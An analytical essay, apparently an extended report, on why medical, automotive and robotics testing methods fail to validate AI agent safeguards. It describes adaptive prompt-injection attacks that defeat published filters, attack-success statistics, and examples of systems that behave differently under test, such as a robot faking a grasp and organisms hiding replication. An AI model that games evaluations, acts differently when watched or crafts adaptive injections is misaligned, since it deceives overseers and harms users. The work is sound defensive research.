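# Where medical, automotive and robotics precedents break down for validating AI agent safeguards

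## How drugs, vehicles and robots are tested, and what agent safeguards must prove

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and services, with effects outside the conversation. An agent that handles invoices, for example, might open a mailbox, look up a supplier in a database and send a payment. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or limit harmful agent actions. It could be a request for a person to approve the payment, a classifier (a second model that labels proposed actions as acceptable or suspect), a sandbox that keeps the agent away from real accounts, or a delay of a few days before a deletion takes effect.

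Safeguards matter most before an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. Leaking a customer list is irreversible because the list can't be made secret again once a stranger has read it, whereas a bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment. Agents can take irreversible actions by mistake or because of a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent serve that person's purpose.

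Medicine distinguishes a measure's efficacy, which is how well it works under controlled test conditions, from its effectiveness, which is how much it reduces harm in ordinary use. The two often differ, and medicine, driving automation and robotics have long experience of the difference, which is why writers on AI safety so often recommend their methods. A borrowed method is useful if it narrows the gap between efficacy and effectiveness. If it doesn't, it gives false comfort, which is evidence that raises confidence in a safeguard but has no bearing on the harm the safeguard must reduce in use.

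### How the older fields reach a safety claim

A drug developer begins with laboratory and animal studies, then tests the drug in people in phases. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen volunteers and is mainly meant to find tolerable doses. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients. Phase 3 randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to either the drug or a comparison treatment. In large groups, random assignment tends to even out age, severity of illness and everything else that could affect the result, including factors nobody thought to measure, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug.

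Drug trials can still miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (by the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of patients when none is harmed). Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of adverse events after approval, a practice called post-market surveillance.

Vehicle developers stage scenarios on closed tracks, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, run many more in simulation, and then drive on public roads. None of these stages is a close equivalent of the phase 3 trial. Developers of automated vehicles also declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate, such as certain streets in daylight and dry weather. Road miles measure exposure, the amount of use over which analysts count harm. They divide reported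 crashes by these miles to get a rate they can compare with that of human drivers, provided the roads and reporting rules are similar.

Engineers test a robot's behaviour in simulation, where collisions do no damage, then repeat the tests on the physical machine because simulated friction and sensors never quite match real ones. Machine-safety standards add a more deductive argument, which relies more on knowing what the machine can physically do than on counting accidents. The builder lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, estimates how severe and how likely each one is, and adds protection, such as an interlock that cuts the power when a gate opens, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

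### Protections that faded outside the study

The surgical safety checklist is probably the best-documented case of a safeguard that did well in a study and much less well afterwards. The World Health Organization (WHO) version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covers 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 treated afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

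Each hospital had a local co-investigator, the support of its administration and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties, and the lead investigators visited every site. Even with this help, the teams carried out all six of the safety steps that the study tracked for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. The study was also an unrandomised before-and-after comparison, and its death rates correspond to only about 56 deaths before and 32 after. At the four sites in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.18).

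Ontario's adoption of surgical safety checklists was close to a test of their effectiveness. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and almost all adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03, P = 0.13). Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

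The checklist may still reduce deaths. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, which would be well worth having from such a simple measure, but it rules out anything like the halving seen in 2009. Ontario's figures did include far more day surgery, where few patients die, but the result for inpatients alone was hardly better. Their death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, close to the starting rate in the eight pilot hospitals, and 1.58% after (P = 0.11).

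One possible reason the effect shrank is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario hospitals reported compliance of 92% in the spring of 2010 and never less than 98% after that June. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reported that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial. Urbach and colleagues pointed to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell sharply among patients with a complete checklist and rose among those with none. Selection probably explains much of that difference, since a team rushing to save a dying patient has less time for a form. The same bias would affect any comparison of agent sessions in which users read the approval prompt with sessions in which they didn't.

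Other studies found mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study by Tillman and colleagues in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% but overall mortality stayed at about 1%. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* linked an adapted checklist to 62% fewer deaths and cited an Australian study that found a 23.3% reduction. Together, these results suggest that checklists help in some places, perhaps where training and commitment come with them, and that the eight-hospital result poorly predicted the effect of a mandate.

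Two driver-assistance technologies that can be in the same car have different safety records. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted. Field data show fewer crashes among vehicles that have it. Partial driving automation steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found little sign that it prevents crashes.

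A likely reason is the driver's role in each system. Emergency braking acts for a second or two and leaves the driving to the person. Partial automation takes over most of the driving but relies on the person to stay alert with little to do. A test-track demonstration with an attentive engineer at the wheel doesn't show how well drivers stay alert on a long commute.

Field data also reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. One is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, describes it in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum). By May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. The complaints established that the fault existed but not how common it was, because a count of complaints doesn't account for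 how much the cars were driven and depends on how many drivers bother to write in.

### One inference and its five assumptions

All three fields rely on the same inference: a harm rate measured on a sample predicts the rate in use. The inference holds if

- (a) hazards do not respond to the safeguard,
- (b) the version tested is the version used,
- (c) testers can sample the conditions of use,
- (d) people see and count the harm, and
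- (e) the subject behaves the same when tested.

A little notation shows where each assumption enters. Let $x$ stand for a situation that the system may meet, $p(x)$ for how often it occurs, and $h$ for the chance of harm when it does, given the version $v$ of the system. Let $d(x)$ be the detection probability, the chance that someone notices and records a harm that has occurred. With a safeguard $s$ in place, the test measures

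$$M = \sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\; h(x, v_{\text{test}}, \text{tested})\; d(x)$$

while the quantity of interest is

$$U = \sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x \mid s)\; h(x, v_{\text{use}}, \text{untested})$$

$M$ estimates $U$ well when the sample is large and the terms match. For the terms to match, the mix of situations in use must not shift because of $s$, the two versions must be equivalent, $p_{\text{test}}$ must resemble $p_{\text{use}}$, $d(x)$ must be close to 1 (or at least known), and being tested must not change $h$. A larger sample reduces the random error in $M$ but doesn't correct a mismatch in any of these terms. Errors can also cancel out, but this isn't reliable.

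The checklist casts some doubt on four of the five assumptions, even though it involves no attacker. For example, hospitals used different versions. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, 79 used a Canadian adaptation, 9 had written their own and only 4 used the WHO original. The differences probably mattered little, since Urbach and colleagues found that the effect hardly varied with the type of checklist. But training and supervision also varied, and these were arguably part of what the 2009 study had tested.

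The conditions of use differed more. Fewer than one in ten patients in the pilot hospitals had outpatient surgery, against about six in ten in Ontario, and half of the pilot sites were in low- or middle-income countries, where death rates started higher and fell further. The studies also counted complications differently. Haynes and colleagues used trained collectors who followed patients through their charts and talked to clinical staff, whereas the Ontario team used administrative records, which it acknowledged were worse for finding complications. A difference in $d(x)$ presumably explains part of the gap between the baseline complication rates of 11.0% in the pilot and 3.86% in Ontario. Deaths are much harder to miss, so the mortality comparison is more trustworthy.

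Both teams raised the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to perform better when they know someone is watching, as a possible explanation for the 2009 result. Haynes and colleagues could partly check this because a data collector stood in the operating room for 37.5% of patients, and that person's presence didn't account for the fall in complications. But the surgical teams knew about the study whether or not a data collector was in the room, so that knowledge could still have improved their performance.

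The remaining assumption, that the hazard doesn't adapt to the safeguard, held in surgery because an infection doesn't adapt to a checklist. A person who writes prompt injections can look for a safeguard's weaknesses and keep revising the text until it gets through (an adaptive attack). This assumption is therefore in doubt for agents, and the other four are also less secure than they were in Ontario. Developers replace models and prompts within weeks or months, agents work across services that nobody listed in advance, a leaked document may leave no visible trace, and a model may detect cues that it is in a test. The next five sections take the assumptions in this order and examine how well founded each of these worries is.

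A low failure rate in a test of an agent safeguard is an estimate of $M$. To make a claim about $U$ from it, the developer needs either a reason to believe that each of the five assumptions holds for the agent in question, or a safeguard whose protection doesn't depend on the doubtful ones.

### Who would borrow, and who objects

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), written by two engineers of critical systems such as aircraft and reactor-shutdown software, makes the most detailed case for borrowing from traditional safety engineering. It divides the traditional process into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, search for hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements cover the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify the implementation, and assemble an assurance case, a structured argument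 that outsiders can challenge. According to the paper, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. The problems have come from requirements that missed a hazard, as in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design mishandled a fault in a single sensor.

If that history is any guide, extensive testing against the wrong list of hazards will not make agents safe. The paper also acknowledges that the process fits general-purpose models badly. Developers of such a model don't know the environment in which it will run, which undermines the first five steps, and nobody understands learned behaviour well enough to specify and verify it in the usual way. According to the paper, red-teaming (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses) and other black-box tests provide very low confidence. It proposes having application developers carry out the early steps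 for particular uses, and surrounding the model with simpler components that engineers can verify, such as a guard that checks each output while the system runs. The proposal borrows mostly architecture and argument, and only secondarily test statistics.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) draws on a different precedent, the management of human error. Aviation and medicine accept that competent people make mistakes and design the surrounding system to limit the damage. The paper matches twelve familiar causes of human error with counterparts in agents. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to a task that needs more context than the model can process. The paper also identifies limits to the parallel. Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, and an agent that has correctly rejected a forbidden action may rephrase it to itself several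 times until it accepts one version. The paper is a research proposal and does not test its mitigations.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings argues from experience with self-driving cars that automation shifts human error from driving to coding, that failures are hard to predict, and that models need maintenance as the world around them changes. One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected that reading and relied on a guess based on the dimensions of an ordinary bus. She wants regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits based on them, much as they might for vehicles. She also wrote that a language model may give its user nonsense while a self-driving car can kill. That contrast has weakened since models began to call tools, because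 an agent with a payment account can do damage without anyone having a chance to read its output and catch the mistake.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 29 researchers repeatedly compared AI with drug development. They found the comparison useful as a case for rigorous validation and continued surveillance, but noted that a drug has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system may change through updates, retraining or shifts in the data it receives. They did not reject trials, since pharmacologists can establish that a drug works without knowing how, and the same reasoning applies to software, though instability makes such studies harder to design and interpret. These are the views of an invited group focused on healthcare, and their list of differences covers change and context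 but not attackers.

Korzekwa (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that the usual product sequence of build, evaluate, then release or send back fails for advanced AI. Testers cannot reliably infer from a finished system's behaviour what it will do once deployed, he argues, and a capable system can do harm during development, before it is evaluated. In one of his examples, human evaluators trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, digital organisms evolved to stop replicating inside the test environment, which spared them from deletion, and kept replicating outside it.

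These small research systems show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in language-model agents. Korzekwa claims no expertise in product regulation, and he thinks rules of this kind may be useful in combination with others. His position is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's than the titles suggest, since all three reject good behaviour in a test as sufficient grounds for release. Bloomfield and Rushby propose guards and layered defences around the model. Korzekwa declines to offer an alternative, partly because he isn't sure which approaches are viable. He also doubts containment, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way around the barriers or persuade a person to open them.

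## Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Engineers who test brakes can safely assume that hazards do not respond to the safeguard. They can measure stopping distances on a sample of icy roads and expect next winter's ice to be about as slippery. The same assumption is reasonable for many of an agent's own mistakes, since adding an approval prompt doesn't make the agent misread dates more often. It fails for prompt injections because attackers can keep revising them until one works.

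### Average cases and chosen cases

Suppose a filter stops 999 of the 1,000 injected texts in a test set. A buyer could treat the one-in-a-thousand miss rate like the failure rate of a brake part if harmful texts reached agents at random from the same pool. But an attacker who finds the one text that works has no reason to send the other 999. The attacker can post that text wherever agents are likely to read it, and the filter may miss it nearly every time.

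A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks, written before the safeguard existed or without knowledge of it. If $h(a)$ is the chance that attack $a$ succeeds, a static evaluation with $n$ attacks estimates the average

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(a_i)$$

The attacker cares about the best attack that a budget $B$ of money, time and attempts can find:

$$h^*(B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} h(a)$$

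Here $A(B)$ is the set of attacks possible with that budget. If $A(B)$ includes the test attacks, $h^*$ can't be lower than $\bar h$, but the test doesn't limit how much higher it can be. A larger test from the same pool would estimate the average more precisely but reveal little more about the maximum. In the notation used earlier for $M$ and $U$, the attacker shifts $p_{\text{use}}(x \mid s)$ towards the situations where $h$ is highest.

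### What repeated attempts add

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports figures that can be compared with this formula. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. With $p = 0.001$ and $k = 100$, the formula gives about 9.5%.

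Rounding could explain the whole difference. A rate that rounds to 0.1% can be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give from 4.9% to 13.9% after 100 attempts. A true rate of 0.055% would give 5.4%, which is in the reported range.

Correlated attempts could explain it too. Suppose attacks work 1.5% of the time on one task in fifteen and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but an attack succeeds within 100 attempts on only about 5.2% of tasks, because repeated attempts on the other tasks never work. For a given average, such variation between tasks always lowers the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds. Learning raises that share, since an attacker who revises a text after each failure should do better on later attempts. Anthropic's two figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

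The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, has newer figures. Anthropic has dropped the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic chose from a red-teaming competition because they tended to work on more than one model. The table compares the new results, and some older ones from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with the results expected under independence.

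| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |

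The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the models. But the formula overshoots, and in most rows it does so by more than rounding can explain. For Opus 5, even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The overshoot is clearest for Opus 4.5, where the formula is close after ten attempts but badly wrong after 100, presumably because some targets gave way early and others resisted nearly every attempt.

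The real risk can exceed the formula's result, though, because the formula takes $p$ from the attacks in the test, and a better attack has a higher $p$. If every attack in the test fails, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, however skilled the attacker.

In Anthropic's more demanding tests of Opus 5, successful attacks clustered in particular scenarios. Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000, all in 13 of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have been broken. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a graphical interface, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about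 7.5%, so an attacker who had found it would need about 13 tries on average to succeed.

Attackers can also choose which kind of agent to attack. Against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in the coding test and 29.7% in a browser test, both without additional safeguards. The attackers and tasks differed, and Anthropic's browser product, Cowork, always runs with safeguards. Still, a developer who had seen only the coding result would have had little warning that attacks would succeed so much more often in the browser test.

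An attacker can reach many agents with one text. If 10,000 sessions read a web page whose hidden instructions work 0.1% of the time, the expected number of compromised sessions is 10. Correlation between sessions changes how much the successes cluster, but the expected number is still 10.

### Fixed attacks compared with adaptive ones

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published safeguards, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Ten protect against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. For each safeguard, the team picked the method it expected to work best. The automated methods all proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text in response. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the safeguards.

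The team tested eight of the safeguards on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks while reading content that an attacker may have altered. The next table gives the results for two models and seven safeguards. The static figures are for one standard attack template from the benchmark. The adaptive figures are the share of scenarios in which an automated search found a successful attack text within 800 queries.

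| Safeguard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
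| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On the static test, the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini was 0% with each of the seven safeguards and with none, so a developer relying on that test couldn't have known whether any of them had an effect. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a safeguard and in 47% to 81% with one. Where it succeeded, it needed a median of between 38 and 110 queries, depending on the safeguard, which an ordinary attacker with access to a similar agent could easily make.

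PIGuard did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its protection may come from blocking content that the agent needed. Knowing the safeguard's design also helped the attacker. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a success rate of 76% without any knowledge of the safeguard and 95% with full knowledge.

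Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

However, most individual submissions failed. In the scenario protected by MELON, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, down from 11.1% without MELON. The safeguard looks excellent when measured by submission, but it was still broken in that scenario because at least one attacker succeeded. The submission success rates also depended on the attackers. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably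 reflects who took part in each challenge and how much practice they'd had.

The attackers were well equipped. For example, the search against the classifiers used their confidence scores, which a real product might not reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each safeguard could be broken and deliberately didn't study how hard it was to break. They also excluded safeguards that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because that design would have blocked the attacks in most of their scenarios.

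*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten safeguards on five models with a much weaker attacker. This attacker doesn't know which safeguard the agent uses and learns only whether its attacks succeed. A separate language model then revises the attack text, for six rounds. Against PIGuard, a filter, the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task rose from 0.0% under the benchmark's static attack to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against DataFilter, another filter, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4% on GPT-4o-mini. Several safeguards that restrict the agent's actions in code mostly withstood the attacks, though they reduced the agent's usefulness to varying degrees.

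Across the two studies, PIGuard's failure rate under adaptive attack ranges from 4.6% to 71%. Some of that range comes from differences in models and tasks, but the attacker's budget probably accounts for a good deal of it. An adaptive attack success rate means little without a description of both the safeguard and the attacker.

A safeguard's failure rate under attack also depends on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify the whole action from requests that let the action depend on what the agent reads, such as asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini failed in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. Open-ended requests are a large part of why people want agents, so an average over a benchmark's mix of tasks may overstate how well a safeguard works, even before an attacker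 chooses which tasks to target.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the success rates of the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each safeguard, averaged across safeguards. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher. But the static tests covered 420 cases, while the adaptive tests covered only 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable, since running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Some of the increase must come from that selection, so these figures are weaker evidence than those from the other two studies.

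He and colleagues then trained their own safeguard, which makes the model check each step against the user's task. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. This is much better evidence than a low static score, but the designers still chose the attackers, and such tests have missed weaknesses before. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen image-recognition defences whose designers had already tested them adaptively.

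Adaptive tests may exaggerate the danger, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are targeting, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the Opus 5 system card, where it calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The argument is stronger for a company's internal agent with private tools than for a product on general sale, which an attacker can buy and practise on before approaching a victim. AutoDojo's attacker also substantially weakened some filters in six rounds, with no knowledge of the safeguard.

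Anthropic's auto mode scans incoming content and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. With auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a set of 129 browser scenarios. However, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relays an outside researcher's report of a successful attack in a different product, though it was not a classic prompt injection.

### Resistant bacteria and hacked cars

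The older fields have also faced threats that adapt. In 1959, doctors in Britain began using methicillin to treat staphylococci that had become resistant to penicillin. The bacteriologist Patricia Jevons reported methicillin-resistant strains in 1961. In 2017, Harkins and colleagues concluded from the genomes of stored samples that this resistance had first emerged in the mid-1940s, probably because of the heavy use of earlier penicillins. A trial of methicillin could correctly measure how many patients recovered and still become a poor guide to the drug's effectiveness once resistant strains had spread.

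Bacterial resistance, however, has to arise by chance and then spread from patient to patient, which gives doctors some time to respond. Someone attacking an agent can read the safeguard's published design, write new attack text in an afternoon and copy it effortlessly. Agents are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can attack its own agent thousands of times in a sandbox without hurting anybody, whereas no one could ethically search for the worst possible infection by giving it to patients.

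Specialists in infectious disease supplement a drug's original trial with continued testing. Hospital laboratories grow bacteria from current patients and measure which drugs stop them, and health agencies pool the results and revise treatment guidelines. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced a benchmark that its models had nearly mastered. But laboratory results stay useful for a while because future bacteria mostly descend from current ones, whereas a new attack on an agent doesn't have to resemble any earlier attack.

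Doctors also combine drugs, for example against tuberculosis. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug, one in a hundred million resists the second, and the two resistances are independent, only one in $10^{14}$ resists both. Anthropic uses similar reasoning for auto mode, arguing that an attack has to defeat the scan and the classifier independently. In the browser test, the combination cut the share of successful attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%.

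Multiplying the two layers' failure rates is much less reliable once an attacker targets both. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% get through both. But if both layers miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and an attacker will look for those attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still succeeded against several filters combined. Stacking safeguards is still worthwhile, but nobody should rely on a combined failure rate calculated this way.

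Vehicle security is a closer parallel because its attackers are people. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, though it knew of no injuries from such an attack. The vulnerability would not have been visible in a count of crashes per mile. The company acted because two people had shown the attack was possible, whereas an ordinary safety recall often follows a pattern of failures or injuries.

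The demonstration also helped prompt UN Regulation 155, which a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted in 2020. The regulation requires manufacturers to show authorities that they can identify threats, test their protections, monitor vehicles on the road and respond to new attacks. Certification lasts at most three years, and manufacturers must report on their monitoring at least once a year. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that manufacturers often use alongside the regulation, gives a method for rating an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment it would require. Neither produces a figure comparable to deaths per million miles. Regulators accept evidence of a manufacturer's ability to find and fix weaknesses because the frequency of past attacks does not reliably predict future ones.

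Unlike in ordinary drug trials and crash tests, practitioners in both branches treat a good result as temporary and keep looking for cases that defeat the protection. Agent developers would do better to borrow from these branches than from the ordinary tests, although practitioners in neither branch claim to know the risk from an attack that nobody has thought of.

### What a red team can establish

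A low attack success rate on a fixed attack set is falsely reassuring when a developer offers it as evidence about attackers who adapt. A high rate is still informative, because an agent that falls for old attacks will presumably fall for new ones. Fixed sets also make it easy to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. Some attackers are opportunists who reuse whatever they find online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against them.

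Adaptive red-teaming is still a remedy, but it can prove only that an attack exists. If the attackers fail, that shows only that they didn't find one with the time and information they had. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an empirical evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Cryptographers can sometimes do better by showing that any attacker with limited computing power would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Nobody has a comparable argument about how a language model will respond to every possible text.

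The rule of three doesn't help with adaptive attackers either. Auto mode stopped every attack in 129 browser scenarios, so the rule would put its true failure rate below about 2.3% of scenarios. But that limit applies only to further scenarios and attackers drawn at random from the same pool, not to an attacker who has read about auto mode and spent a month working on it.

Comparisons between versions are easier to defend than absolute rates. In the Shade coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, with the same scenarios and number of attempts. But Gray Swan's tool had learned its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so some of the improvement may reflect attacks that suited those models better. Readers can judge such a claim only if they are told who attacked, what the attackers knew, what feedback they received,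 how many attempts they made and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios.

If an action can't be undone, one successful attack may be enough to cause harm, so the developer also has to decide what a compromised agent could do. Anthropic reports low attack success rates for its own models but still writes that protection inside the model will never be fully effective and can't be the only defense.

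## Systems that change before the evidence is in

A medicine sold ten years after its trial is usually the same medicine the trial tested. But an AI agent's developer may replace the model, reword the prompt or connect a new tool while still collecting evidence on the previous version. Unless the developer can show that the old and new versions are equivalent in the ways that matter, it has to collect enough evidence on each version before making the next change.

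### How much harm-free use is enough

Suppose every session carries the same chance $F$ of harm, independently of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ sessions without harm is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $F$, a tester needs so many harm-free sessions that a system with rate $F$ would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

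The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-F)$ is very close to $-F$ when $F$ is small. Rearranging it gives the rule of three, an upper bound of about $3/n$ after $n$ harm-free sessions. The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would produce such a record at most one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to automated vehicles. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle's death rate is no higher, its developer would need 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

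A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety with respect to fatal crashes by test-driving alone. Injuries and crashes of all kinds are much more common, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough for them in theory.

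### What Waymo's record can and can't support

Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. In March, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, said it was driving over 4 million miles a week. It had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of that month and reports 271.3 million by the end of June, an average of about 3.9 million a week in between. At about 4 million miles a week, one version would have to stay unchanged for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles, even if nobody died.

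By the end of June, all versions of Waymo's system together had driven slightly fewer miles than RAND's 275 million. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. RAND's figure is only a rough guide to what Waymo would need, because it is based on all US roads, while Waymo's published comparisons cover surface streets in the cities where it operates.

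Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in the same areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A version with no such crash would beat that benchmark after about 14 million miles, which Waymo drives in less than four weeks. Waymo's record implies about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 at the human rate. A version that matched Waymo's record would have about an 85% chance of completing the 14 million miles without one. If each release stays in service for a month, it is therefore realistic to test each one separately for serious injuries, though not for deaths.

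Waymo mostly pools its miles across software releases. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that vehicle-safety researchers often group versions of a technology, even from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much the service has changed the number of crashes so far, but much less useful for judging the newest release. If a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, the fleet would have about ten such crashes instead of five, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

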